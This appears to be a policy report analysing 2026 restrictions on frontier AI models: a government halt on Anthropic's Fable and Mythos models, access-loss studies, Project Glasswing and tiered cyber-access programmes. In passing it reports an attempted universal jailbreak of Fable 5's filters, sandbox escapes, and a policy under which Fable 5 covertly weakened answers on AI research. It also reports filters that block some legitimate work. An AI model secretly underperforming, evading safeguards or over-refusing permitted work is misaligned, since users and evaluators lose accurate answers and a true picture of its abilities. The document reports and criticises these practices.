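"Approval in practice" is a fair description of what happened in late June, although a real licensing scheme would require permission before every launch. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June without a licence, after the government had helped to test its safeguards, and OpenAI was under no legal order. As the Center for American Progress argues, the lack of a formal requirement probably mattered little to OpenAI at the time. It is harder to say how well the description fits the months since, because the framework that replaced these improvised decisions is unpublished.

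### The case for a power to stop a release

Some of the strongest critics of the June order think the government should have a similar power. Anthropic accepts in its statement that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress thinks the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, review by the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

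The reason for such a power is that it lets officials act quickly. If testers found that a released model would guide a beginner through an attack on a hospital, people could die while officials waited for Congress or a full hearing. Developers may not act quickly enough themselves, since they lose money and customers every day a model is offline. They also have little reason to complain if officials believe the warnings developers themselves have given. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

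Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) objects that a ban can only delay the problem. It assumes that other frontier models are at most a few months behind and open models less than a year. Defenders can use a few months to repair software, so the objection is weaker than it seems. But a ban gives them that time only if the model does something dangerous that attackers can't get elsewhere, and Anthropic's tests suggest that the behaviour that set off the June order didn't meet that condition.

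A law could deal with this by letting officials halt a model immediately but ending the halt after, say, 14 days unless they showed a court what the model could do that available models could not. Officials could present secret evidence in private. Under such a rule, the government would have had to justify the June order in court or drop it by the 26th, the day it allowed a few users back onto Mythos 5.

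### What developers lost with Fable 5

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) provides the best measurement of the shutdown's effects. Hua, a Harvard researcher, used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together. Programmers propose changes in "pull requests", which someone with permission can accept by merging them into the project. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can add a line naming the model that helped, so Hua could see who had used Fable 5.

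The affected group consisted of 297 developers who had opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 during its first three days. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and had no pull request naming Fable 5. Hua divided the seven weeks from 26 May into four phases and left out the days just after each switch, when new pull requests might contain code written with the previous model. The affected developers' raw figures were:

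| Phase | Dates | Fable 5 | Claude-labelled pull requests naming Fable 5 | All pull requests merged within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 26 May to 9 June | Not yet released | None | 92.7% |
| P1 | 9 to 12 June | Available | 82.3% | 94.6% |
| P2 | 15 to 30 June | Suspended | 0.9% | 91.8% |
| P3 | 2 to 15 July | Available again | 26.9% | 90.5% |

The merge rate was lower after Fable 5 returned than while it was off. Taken alone, this would suggest that getting the better model back did harm, but early July also brought a public holiday and a new rival model from Anthropic. Hua therefore set the change among Fable 5 users against the change among the controls on the same days, using a difference-in-differences model that can be written as:

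$$M_{it} = a_i + d_t + F_i\,(b_0 P_{0t} + b_1 P_{1t} + b_3 P_{3t}) + e_{it}$$

Here $M_{it}$ is 1 if a pull request that developer $i$ opened on day $t$ was merged within a week, and 0 otherwise. The term $a_i$ removes lasting differences between developers, $d_t$ removes whatever affected everyone that day, and $e_{it}$ is the remaining variation. $F_i$ is 1 for the Fable 5 users and 0 for the controls, and each $P$ is 1 during its own phase and 0 otherwise. Each $b$ therefore compares one phase with the suspension for the Fable 5 users, adjusted for the change among the controls. The effect of access is the average of the coefficients for the two phases with Fable 5, $(b_1 + b_3)/2$.

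Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests that were merged by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. That is about 14 more merges per 1,000 pull requests, but the data are also consistent with anything from 14 fewer to 43 more. Developers with access didn't use Fable 5 for every pull request. Adjusting for this gives an estimate of 2.7 points for each pull request that did use it, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

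One of Hua's many checks was a placebo test comparing P0 with P2. Nobody had Fable 5 in either period, so the test should have found no difference. The result was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is consistent with zero but larger in magnitude than the main estimate, and shows how much the figures can move by chance. Other ways of weighting the developers or defining success gave results between −0.1 and +3.7 points. One was statistically significant, at +3.6 points, when Hua included every pull request, with or without a model's name, and counted each developer equally. The typical developer may therefore have gained a little more than the average across pull requests.

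Hua also looked at developers who moved to a newer Claude model at five releases during 2026. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). This is weaker evidence of causation because the developers chose when to switch, but the sample is larger and the estimate much more precise. Across six releases, their weekly merged pull requests rose by 2.4% (interval −4.9% to +10.2%) relative to developers who didn't switch.

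These findings reflect only the loss of the most recent improvement in capability. Opus 4.8 had come out just 12 days before Fable 5 and scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming skill, against 80.0% for Fable 5. Hua's explanation is that developers mostly delegate tasks that the older model could already do. The affected developers also had access to Fable 5 for only three days, hardly long enough to build a product or workflow around it.

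The merge rate is also a limited measure, because more than nine in ten pull requests were merged in every phase, which left a better model little room to raise it. In a sample of 2,019, developers had merged 95% themselves, usually within half an hour, so a merge mainly shows that the developer was satisfied. The rate would be the same if Fable 5 let someone finish in two hours what would have taken five with Opus 4.8. Hua could identify Claude's involvement in only about 7% of the affected developers' pull requests during the suspension. The stricter filter added in July may also have hidden some benefit, since it sent more coding requests to Opus 4.8 even when the user had chosen Fable 5.

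The study is still useful to officials weighing a short restriction. For everyday programming on public projects, losing the newest model for a few weeks seems to do little harm if a nearly equal one remains. This finding doesn't extend to Mythos 5's partners, who were looking for security flaws, a task where the gap between models may matter much more.

### Earlier bans on ChatGPT

Two studies examine an earlier and larger loss of access, Italy's ban on ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023, when few comparable chatbots existed. In *The heterogeneous productivity effects of generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared Italian GitHub users' work in the four days before and after the ban began. They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of that work, but less experienced users did better without ChatGPT.

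Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban and reached a different conclusion. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks it lasted and four weeks afterwards. Losing ChatGPT reduced Italian developers' output of new projects, saved code changes and pull requests by 6.4%. Their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT returned, knowledge-sharing activities, such as reviewing other people's code, rose by 9.6%. Having ChatGPT raised novices' output the most, the opposite of the earlier finding.

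The third study concerns people who were never supposed to have access, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, Russia and several other countries. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a classifier to recognise scientific abstracts that ChatGPT had polished, partly by its frequent use of words such as "delve". They applied it to preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review) from biology, medicine, computing and other fields.

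In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, its use in prohibited countries did not differ significantly from use elsewhere. Over the whole period to March 2024, use was higher in prohibited countries, by 7.9 percentage points in the biomedical preprints and 2.2 points in the other preprints. By August 2023, the classifier flagged ChatGPT use in about 22% of preprints from China and 11% from countries with legal access. Chinese scientists could buy approved accounts and foreign phone numbers online, or go through intermediaries.

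Demand might explain part of the gap, because scientists who don't write English as a first language have more use for a tool that polishes it. Bao and colleagues therefore compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still higher where OpenAI prohibited it. This comparison only partly rules out demand as an explanation. The classifier also infers use from wording, so it would miss scientists who used ChatGPT for analysis but wrote their own abstracts. The study is good evidence that the restriction was widely evaded, but weaker evidence that it had no effect.

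### Why the findings differ

| Study | What people lost | What they could still use | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8, a slightly weaker model | 7 weeks in 2026 | No clear change in merge rate |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky | ChatGPT | Mostly older tools, such as code completion | 8 days in 2023 | No clear overall change in output |
| Bonabi and colleagues | ChatGPT | The same | 16 weeks in 2023 | 6.4% less output |
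| Bao and colleagues | Legal access to ChatGPT | ChatGPT through workarounds | November 2022 to March 2024 | Use no lower, later higher |

What users can switch to probably matters most. An Italian developer who lost a general chatbot in 2023 was left with tools that could complete a line of code but not discuss it, while a Fable 5 user in 2026 still had one of the best models in the world. Officials therefore shouldn't use the 6.4% figure from 2023 to estimate the effect of restricting one model among many. It may be closer to the effect of losing all of them.

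Studies of Italy's ban disagree partly because they cover different lengths of time. In the first four days of a ban, people can finish work they had already planned, and four days is too short to affect whether they learn a programming language. A longer study can capture slower effects, but it is also more likely to pick up other changes that happened in Italy and not in France or Portugal.

The studies also measured different things. Bonabi and colleagues counted how much work people did, while Hua's main result is about how often work was accepted. The interval around Hua's estimate for the volume of merged work after upgrades extends to +10.2%, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the Italian one.

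Selective bans were also harder to enforce than a full shutdown, because they depend on checking users' location or identity, and determined users get around the checks. Anthropic's shutdown applied to everyone, and use of Fable 5 fell to almost nothing within a day. If Anthropic had been able to bar only foreign nationals, some would probably have evaded the ban, as users did with OpenAI's. Officials who want an effective restriction may therefore have to choose between limiting access to a short list of known organisations and shutting it off for everyone.

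### Costs that a short interruption hides

Hua's study tracked pull requests, so it could follow developers who kept working, but not a startup that had planned a product around Fable 5 and dropped it when the model was withdrawn. If the June order made all developers more cautious about building on American models, the comparison would have missed that too, because the Opus 4.8 users in the control group would also have become more cautious.

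Kahn suggested within hours of the shutdown that it might make investors less keen on Anthropic's planned share sale. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. European politicians, according to Sobhan, called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. These predictions and reactions came before anyone had data. They are plausible because Lutnick had kept the power to reimpose the controls after the models returned, so a foreign bank choosing a supplier in July had to consider that it could lose access again without warning.

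The effect on researchers could last longest. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees could not legally use their own company's best models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would push Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China. Any such effect would be almost impossible to see in a single month's records, because people rarely move country within 19 days and those who leave may have several reasons.

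Researchers could look for these effects over a year or two. They could compare investment in startups that build on closed American models with investment in startups that use open-weight ones, before and after June 2026. They could also track whether foreign researchers left companies that had faced restrictions sooner than they left similar companies that had not. Both comparisons would be less precise than Hua's, because other things change over a year and several companies now face the threat of restriction. Interviews with founders who changed their plans would help, since they may be the only people who know what they decided not to build.

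## Programmes that give selected partners early access

Partner programmes restrict a model from the start, unlike the June shutdown, which took a model away from people who were already using it. They are meant to let trusted organisations repair software before attackers have similar tools. The best-documented one, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, found flaws much faster than people could repair them. Within about a month, a competitor had a model that scored about as well on hacking benchmarks.

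### From 50 partners to open applications

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners on 7 April, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners received a large subsidy as well as early access, which makes it harder to tell how much the access alone achieved.

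On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. Many of these members work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic split access a week later, with Mythos 5 for vetted users and Fable 5 for the public. The price for partners was less than half that of Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, but the testers did not try to get around the filters. UK AISI did try, and made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short session.

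In August, Anthropic added an option between full access and none, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs, but they can't send it prompts of their own. This is safer than direct access because a customer can't steer the model towards writing an attack. A criminal could still copy an open-source project, scan the copy and learn where the flaws are, so Anthropic still needs to know who its customers are.

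In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously covered only weaker models. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd) reports that the merged programme has three tiers of access, with Glasswing members in the top one. Kovacs (2026) covered the newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, in November in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. Members have thus had access to a series of restricted models since April, which strengthens the objection from cumulative innovation.

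### What applicants must prove

OpenAI let people apply earlier. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, described three levels of access. In its example, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration attack for a published flaw. The version for vetted defenders wrote the attack but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialists such as penetration testers (people hired to break into a system to find its weaknesses), wrote the attack and ran it. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

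OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. Its two tiers, and the three in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), work as follows:

| Tier | Who may apply | What the developer checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Identity, type of work, account security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Also the team's record, staff background checks and device controls | Penetration testing, writing exploits |
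| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users each | In-depth review with the US government | Testing power grids, flight systems and the like |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Identity, intended use, risk | Fewer refusals on several models, but not on GPT-6.2 |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Similar factors, plus a security setup for GPT-6 Cyber | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2, and specialised cyber models |

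Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has made Red Team applicants wait longer. It sets no target time for the top tier. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation can still qualify for the Red Team tier if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers, and can show public information about its services and evidence of recent work.

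These rules are clearer than the government's, since the executive order set no public criteria for trusted partners, but they still leave the developer a lot of discretion. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access whenever it thinks activity breaks its policies, and neither company describes an independent appeal. Anthropic also relies partly on applicants' statements about their security, which may not reveal a weak supplier like the contractor through whom outsiders reached Mythos in April.

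### Found, confirmed and repaired

Press reports often mix two sets of results. The first covers the partners' own software. By 22 May, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's delivery network, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired, but Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser.

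The second set covers open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself, using Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) gave these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 37,966 | Candidates from the models, most of them unchecked |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms tried to reproduce |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Real bugs, including some that others had already reported or that maintainers won't fix |
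| Reported | 5,087 | 1,862 after review and 3,225 sent without an independent check |
| Repaired | 629 | Fixes released, though users may not have installed them |

Maintainers had therefore repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them, or under 2% of the candidates. The dashboard also shows about 4,100 more confirmed bugs than bugs reported after review. Some of these were already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet reported many real ones because it lacks the capacity.

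Critics often quote a lower figure for repairs. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, a list of individual findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger gained 15 fixes between early September and November. But the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. Anthropic has not explained the difference. The ledger may lag because it names a project only when the disclosure period ends.

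Even the higher figure comes to only about 26 repairs a week, while the models added about 1,500 candidates a week. At that repair rate, maintainers would need more than three years to repair everything already reported to them. Some reports are wrong or duplicated, which would shorten the list, but new ones keep arriving.

Garrity also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the reviewed findings were real, given that the ledger lists about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Anthropic's definition partly resolves this, because it counts a bug as real even if someone else reported it first. That is reasonable for measuring how well a model recognises bugs, but the resulting figure overstates how much the programme added, since a flaw that someone else had already reported would probably have been repaired anyway. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to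 Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

The models also overrate the severity of the flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. Anthropic's early reports of thousands of serious flaws in open-source code relied on the models' ratings, so the number that maintainers would call serious is probably much lower.

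Results are worse when no outside firm filters the reports. Curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, joined Anthropic's automated scanning service in late October, and its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, described the service in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Of the first 34 reports that Stenberg assessed or published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine still needed a decision, according to VulnCheck. Other AI tools had already searched curl, so a less thoroughly examined project would probably have more real flaws left to find.

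### The missing comparison

None of these counts shows how many flaws the same people would have found and fixed without Mythos. The 271 flaws Mozilla found with Mythos were over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The increase is large enough that the newer model probably helped a lot, but it is hard to say how much of the increase it explains. The browser had changed between versions, and Mozilla may have put in more effort or used better software around the model.

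A second result suggests that who owns the code matters at least as much as which model is used. In three weeks, businesses used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. By that time, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference to businesses being able to repair their own code directly, while an open-source fix usually has to go through a volunteer. The two groups had different flaws to fix, so this doesn't show that Opus was better than Mythos, but it does suggest that many repairs did not need a restricted model.

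In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. SecurityWeek reported that Stenberg, after an early test on curl, saw no evidence that Mythos was more than a little better than earlier tools and called the excitement "primarily marketing". That test produced five reports and one confirmed vulnerability. The result is useful evidence about one carefully maintained project, but it doesn't outweigh Mozilla's experience with a much larger one, or UK AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks.

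It is also unknown how many attacks the repairs prevented. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. The low number could mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that defenders repaired them in time, which was the purpose of the programme. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing which flaws attackers would have found on their own.

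Anthropic could have learned more from the way it expanded the programme. The first 50 organisations got Mythos Preview eight weeks before the next 150. Researchers could compare how fast each group released security fixes before April and during those eight weeks, although the comparison would be imperfect because the first group contained many of the largest technology companies. Now that applicants have to queue, Anthropic could make a better comparison. It could choose at random which equally qualified teams to admit first, with almost no disadvantage to anyone, and compare their fixes with those of the teams still waiting.

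### Who had to wait

Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. In June, a little over 200 companies and governments had Mythos Preview, at most about one in a thousand of that number. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access. A large bank can afford to lobby for that long, but a district hospital or a five-person software firm probably can't. Neither of these smaller organisations would have met a standard based on harm to 100 million people.

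Organisations outside the programme might also not hear about its discoveries. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had changed its policy on what partners could share, amid complaints that the limits put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. Representative Josh Gottheimer had written to Amodei that no contract should stop a company from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Limits on sharing can be sensible while a flaw is unfixed, because a warning may tell attackers where to look. They are much harder to defend when another organisation runs the same software and could protect itself by switching off one feature.

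Volunteer maintainers had a different problem, because they received the findings whether or not they had the model. Several told Anthropic in May that they were short of time, and some asked it to slow down. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by October the company had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and described its own staff as the bottleneck. Anthropic then launched the scanning service that curl joined, which lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Maintainers can get all the findings at once if they want them, but checking 34 reports to find six minor flaws is a poor use of a volunteer's time. The $35 million in credits for open-source security that Anthropic announced in August would help more if projects could also use some of it to pay people.

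SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access in the June expansion. Ten days later, the Commerce Department's order cut off all foreign users. The US government still helps review every application to the top tier, so a European electricity company that wants to test its own grid at that level needs approval from an American company that consults American officials.

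Since October, individuals and small firms have been able to apply for Anthropic's lowest tier, which means far fewer defenders are excluded outright. But many small organisations pay another firm to do their security work, and both programmes restrict that. OpenAI bars Daybreak users from extending it to customers and directs firms that want to do so to a separate partner programme. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product, which it aims to give in about a week. These rules stop a vetted firm from reselling access to someone the developer has never checked, but they also delay help to the organisations least able to protect themselves.

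### Requests that go to a weaker model

Everyone else uses Fable, and is notified whenever its filters pass a request to a weaker model. At launch this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varies widely between users. If 1% of all sessions concerned biology and the filters caught every one, those sessions would add only one percentage point to the average, but biologists would never get an answer from Fable in their own field.

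Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 at launch because it was no longer sure that blocking a short list of questions about weapons was enough. It gave the example of designing harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class models predicted how changes to such a virus would affect its outer shell better than specialised models did, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

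Anthropic's tests give some idea of what biologists lost. In blinded comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. The company also said Mythos 5 had made parts of drug design about ten times faster for its protein specialists. Both results come from the developer's staff, and the hypotheses they preferred were not necessarily correct. Still, a cancer researcher whose question goes to Opus probably gets a worse answer than the public model could have given.

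Approved biologists can now avoid this. George Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes a Life Sciences Verification Program that opened alongside the one for security. Anthropic had planned to remove only the biology and chemistry filters for these users and keep the cyber filters. That is sensible, since someone studying proteins doesn't need a model that writes exploits.

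Anthropic has not published the share of blocked security requests that were harmless. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was deliberately cautious at launch and that Fable would block some legitimate work. Vetting reduces the problem, but both companies warn approved users that the filters may still stop permitted tasks. OpenAI asks them to report such cases to its support staff, which a defender investigating a live attack may not have time to do.

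The under-5% figure can't show the overall burden, because it counts sessions rather than lost work. Rerouting a question in the middle of a week-long analysis could spoil the whole result, while rerouting one about a school chemistry exercise does almost no harm. People who gave up on Fable after a few false alarms would also have lowered the figure, because their later requests no longer counted.

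### The hidden limits on AI research

Under another restriction, Fable 5 would weaken its answers when it detected work on developing frontier AI, such as building the systems that train large models, and users would have no way of knowing. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Researchers noticed the covert limits within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "anti-science", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for anyone else who tried to do the same. Anthropic had defended the limits as a way to avoid helping the developers most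 willing to break its terms.

On 10 June, a day after the launch, it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limits visible, but it did not promise to remove them. It warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filters.

Although the percentage was small, users couldn't tell which answers Fable had weakened, so they had reason to doubt every disappointing answer in this area. An outside evaluator testing whether Fable could speed up AI research might have recorded a low score and concluded that the model lacked the skill. Repeating the test would not have exposed this false negative. With an open refusal, the evaluator would at least know to ask for a different version.

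Howard's objection also applies to the visible limits. A developer has a legitimate interest in keeping rivals from copying its product, but it has a weaker claim to decide who may study AI, especially since the people with the most reason to test its safety claims often work on the same kinds of systems as its competitors do.

### How long the ability stayed scarce

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. The first came sooner:

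| Date in 2026 | Event | Weeks after Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations | 0 |
| Late April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards | 2 |
| 7 May | OpenAI gives GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders | 4 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards | 9 |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 30 |

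The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored roughly as well as Mythos on cyberattack benchmarks. OpenAI did not expect this version to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5, so the public model probably had similar ability about two weeks after Glasswing began. From then on, OpenAI was mainly restricting access to a model that refused fewer requests. An attacker who could get past the public model's refusals would no longer have needed access to Mythos from Anthropic. However, benchmarks can miss differences in long, difficult attacks, so similar scores don't prove that the models were equally dangerous.

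The restriction lasted longer for people who wanted a model they could run themselves. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its parameters in November. In December the model led the open-weight models on a broad index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best open-weight models remain some months behind the best closed ones. The 30 weeks in the table are close to the past lag of about eight months that Ee and Kraprayoon gave, but they do not measure the gap in hacking ability, because Moonshot and Anthropic reported results on different tests.

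Attempts to repeat Mythos' results with open models have reproduced only the easier parts. Neither the startup Aisle's test nor Anthropic's check of Kimi K2.7 involved searching millions of lines of code for a flaw nobody had noticed. A government tester could find out whether Kimi K3.1 Pro can match Mythos on harder tasks by running it on the simulated networks that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. The tester wouldn't need permission from the developer, Moonshot, because anyone can download the model.

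Moonshot also tried to make the model less useful to attackers by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement between the two generations.

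Most of the skill probably survived because breaking software draws on the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. Anyone with enough computing power can also train the downloaded model on the missing material. Che and colleagues recovered much of the biology knowledge that other methods had removed from a small model, though teaching a model something it never learned may be harder than restoring what it lost. Moonshot's step is still worth copying because it makes attacks harder for unskilled attackers and needs no list of approved users, but it can't provide a head start comparable to the one Glasswing was meant to give.

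### The attacks of autumn 2026

By September, attackers had caught up enough for attacks to rise visibly. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since that month in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

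Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, roughly eight times the daily rate in spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month (*Double Trouble*, Nippon.com, 2026). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the number of reports can't show how many would have happened without it. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*, Newsweek, 2026).

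Kimi K3.1 Pro does not explain the rise, because its parameters became public only in November. The British centre also described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. If that's right, most victims could have stopped the attacks without Mythos by installing existing updates and protecting their passwords. A programme that finds unknown flaws in major software does little for an organisation that has not repaired the known ones.

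The rise is therefore weak evidence against Glasswing. Without the programme, attackers might also have had unrepaired flaws in browsers and operating systems to exploit, which would have made the autumn worse. The illegal resale of closed models is more directly relevant, because it let some attackers get around developers' account checks without waiting for an open-weight equivalent. Neither the British nor the Japanese figures separate these attacks from those that used open models, so they can't show which route matters more.

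### Why American firms use Chinese models

Restriction might also push ordinary customers towards models that nobody can withdraw. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor as examples. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

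According to the House report, companies use the Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Price is the most plausible main reason. A company that handles millions of customer messages saves money on each one by using a cheaper model, and Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Airbnb and DoorDash also have little need for the hacking or biology skills that American developers restrict. The maker of Cursor has more reason to object to the safeguards, because the filter added to Fable in July sends some ordinary coding requests to a weaker model.

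However, customisation depends partly on access. A company can retrain an open-weight model on its own data and run it on its own machines for as long as it likes. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models on servers that they or their cloud partners control, for both commercial and safety reasons, and would probably do so without any government restriction. The June shutdown gave customers another reason to want their own copy and may have influenced some decisions, but the three reasons in the House report would have applied without it.

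Company records could help show whether firms switched away from American models because of price or because they feared losing access. If price was the reason, firms should have switched when the price gap grew, and those with the largest AI bills should have switched first. If fear was the reason, the number of firms switching should have jumped after 12 June, especially among those with foreign staff and those that had just started using Fable 5. Researchers could also ask companies whether they would return to an American model at the same price, and whether a guarantee against sudden withdrawal would change their answer.

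The committees' proposals would work differently depending on the cause. A ban on Chinese models in federal work would make contractors pay more for closed models, while an American open model of similar quality would meet the demand for low prices and customisation. Chinese companies may also stop supplying free models. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) that Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November without releasing the parameters.

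## What restriction did to research in other technologies

Project Glasswing is eight months old, so it is too early to know how its restrictions affected later inventions. In older cases, researchers have measured what happened when the US government ordered patents kept secret, when it tightened the rules for handling dangerous germs, and when owners opened up mice, cell lines and confidential data that had been hard to get. The most careful study of secrecy found real losses, but mainly among firms outside the government's research programme.

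### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office withhold patents and order inventors to keep their applications secret for as long as disclosure might harm public safety or defence. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) describes how examiners passed sensitive applications to reviewers from four agencies. One agency could impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to lift it, and a wartime official admitted that the "natural tendency" was to play safe and leave orders in place. Inventors could not appeal, and those who broke an order risked up to two years in prison.

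The office issued about 11,200 orders in fields such as radar, synthetic rubber and cryptography, or roughly one for every 25 patent applications. It lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945, apart from those on nuclear energy.

A simple comparison of secret and public patents would be misleading because the reviewers picked out the important inventions. Secret patents eventually received more than 1.5 times as many citations (references from later patents) as typical patents from the same field and year. Gross therefore used the common end date. An application from 1940 could stay secret for years, while one from early 1945 stayed secret for months. The effect of a shorter period of secrecy is then

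$$(S_{1945} - N_{1945}) - (S_{1940} - N_{1940})$$

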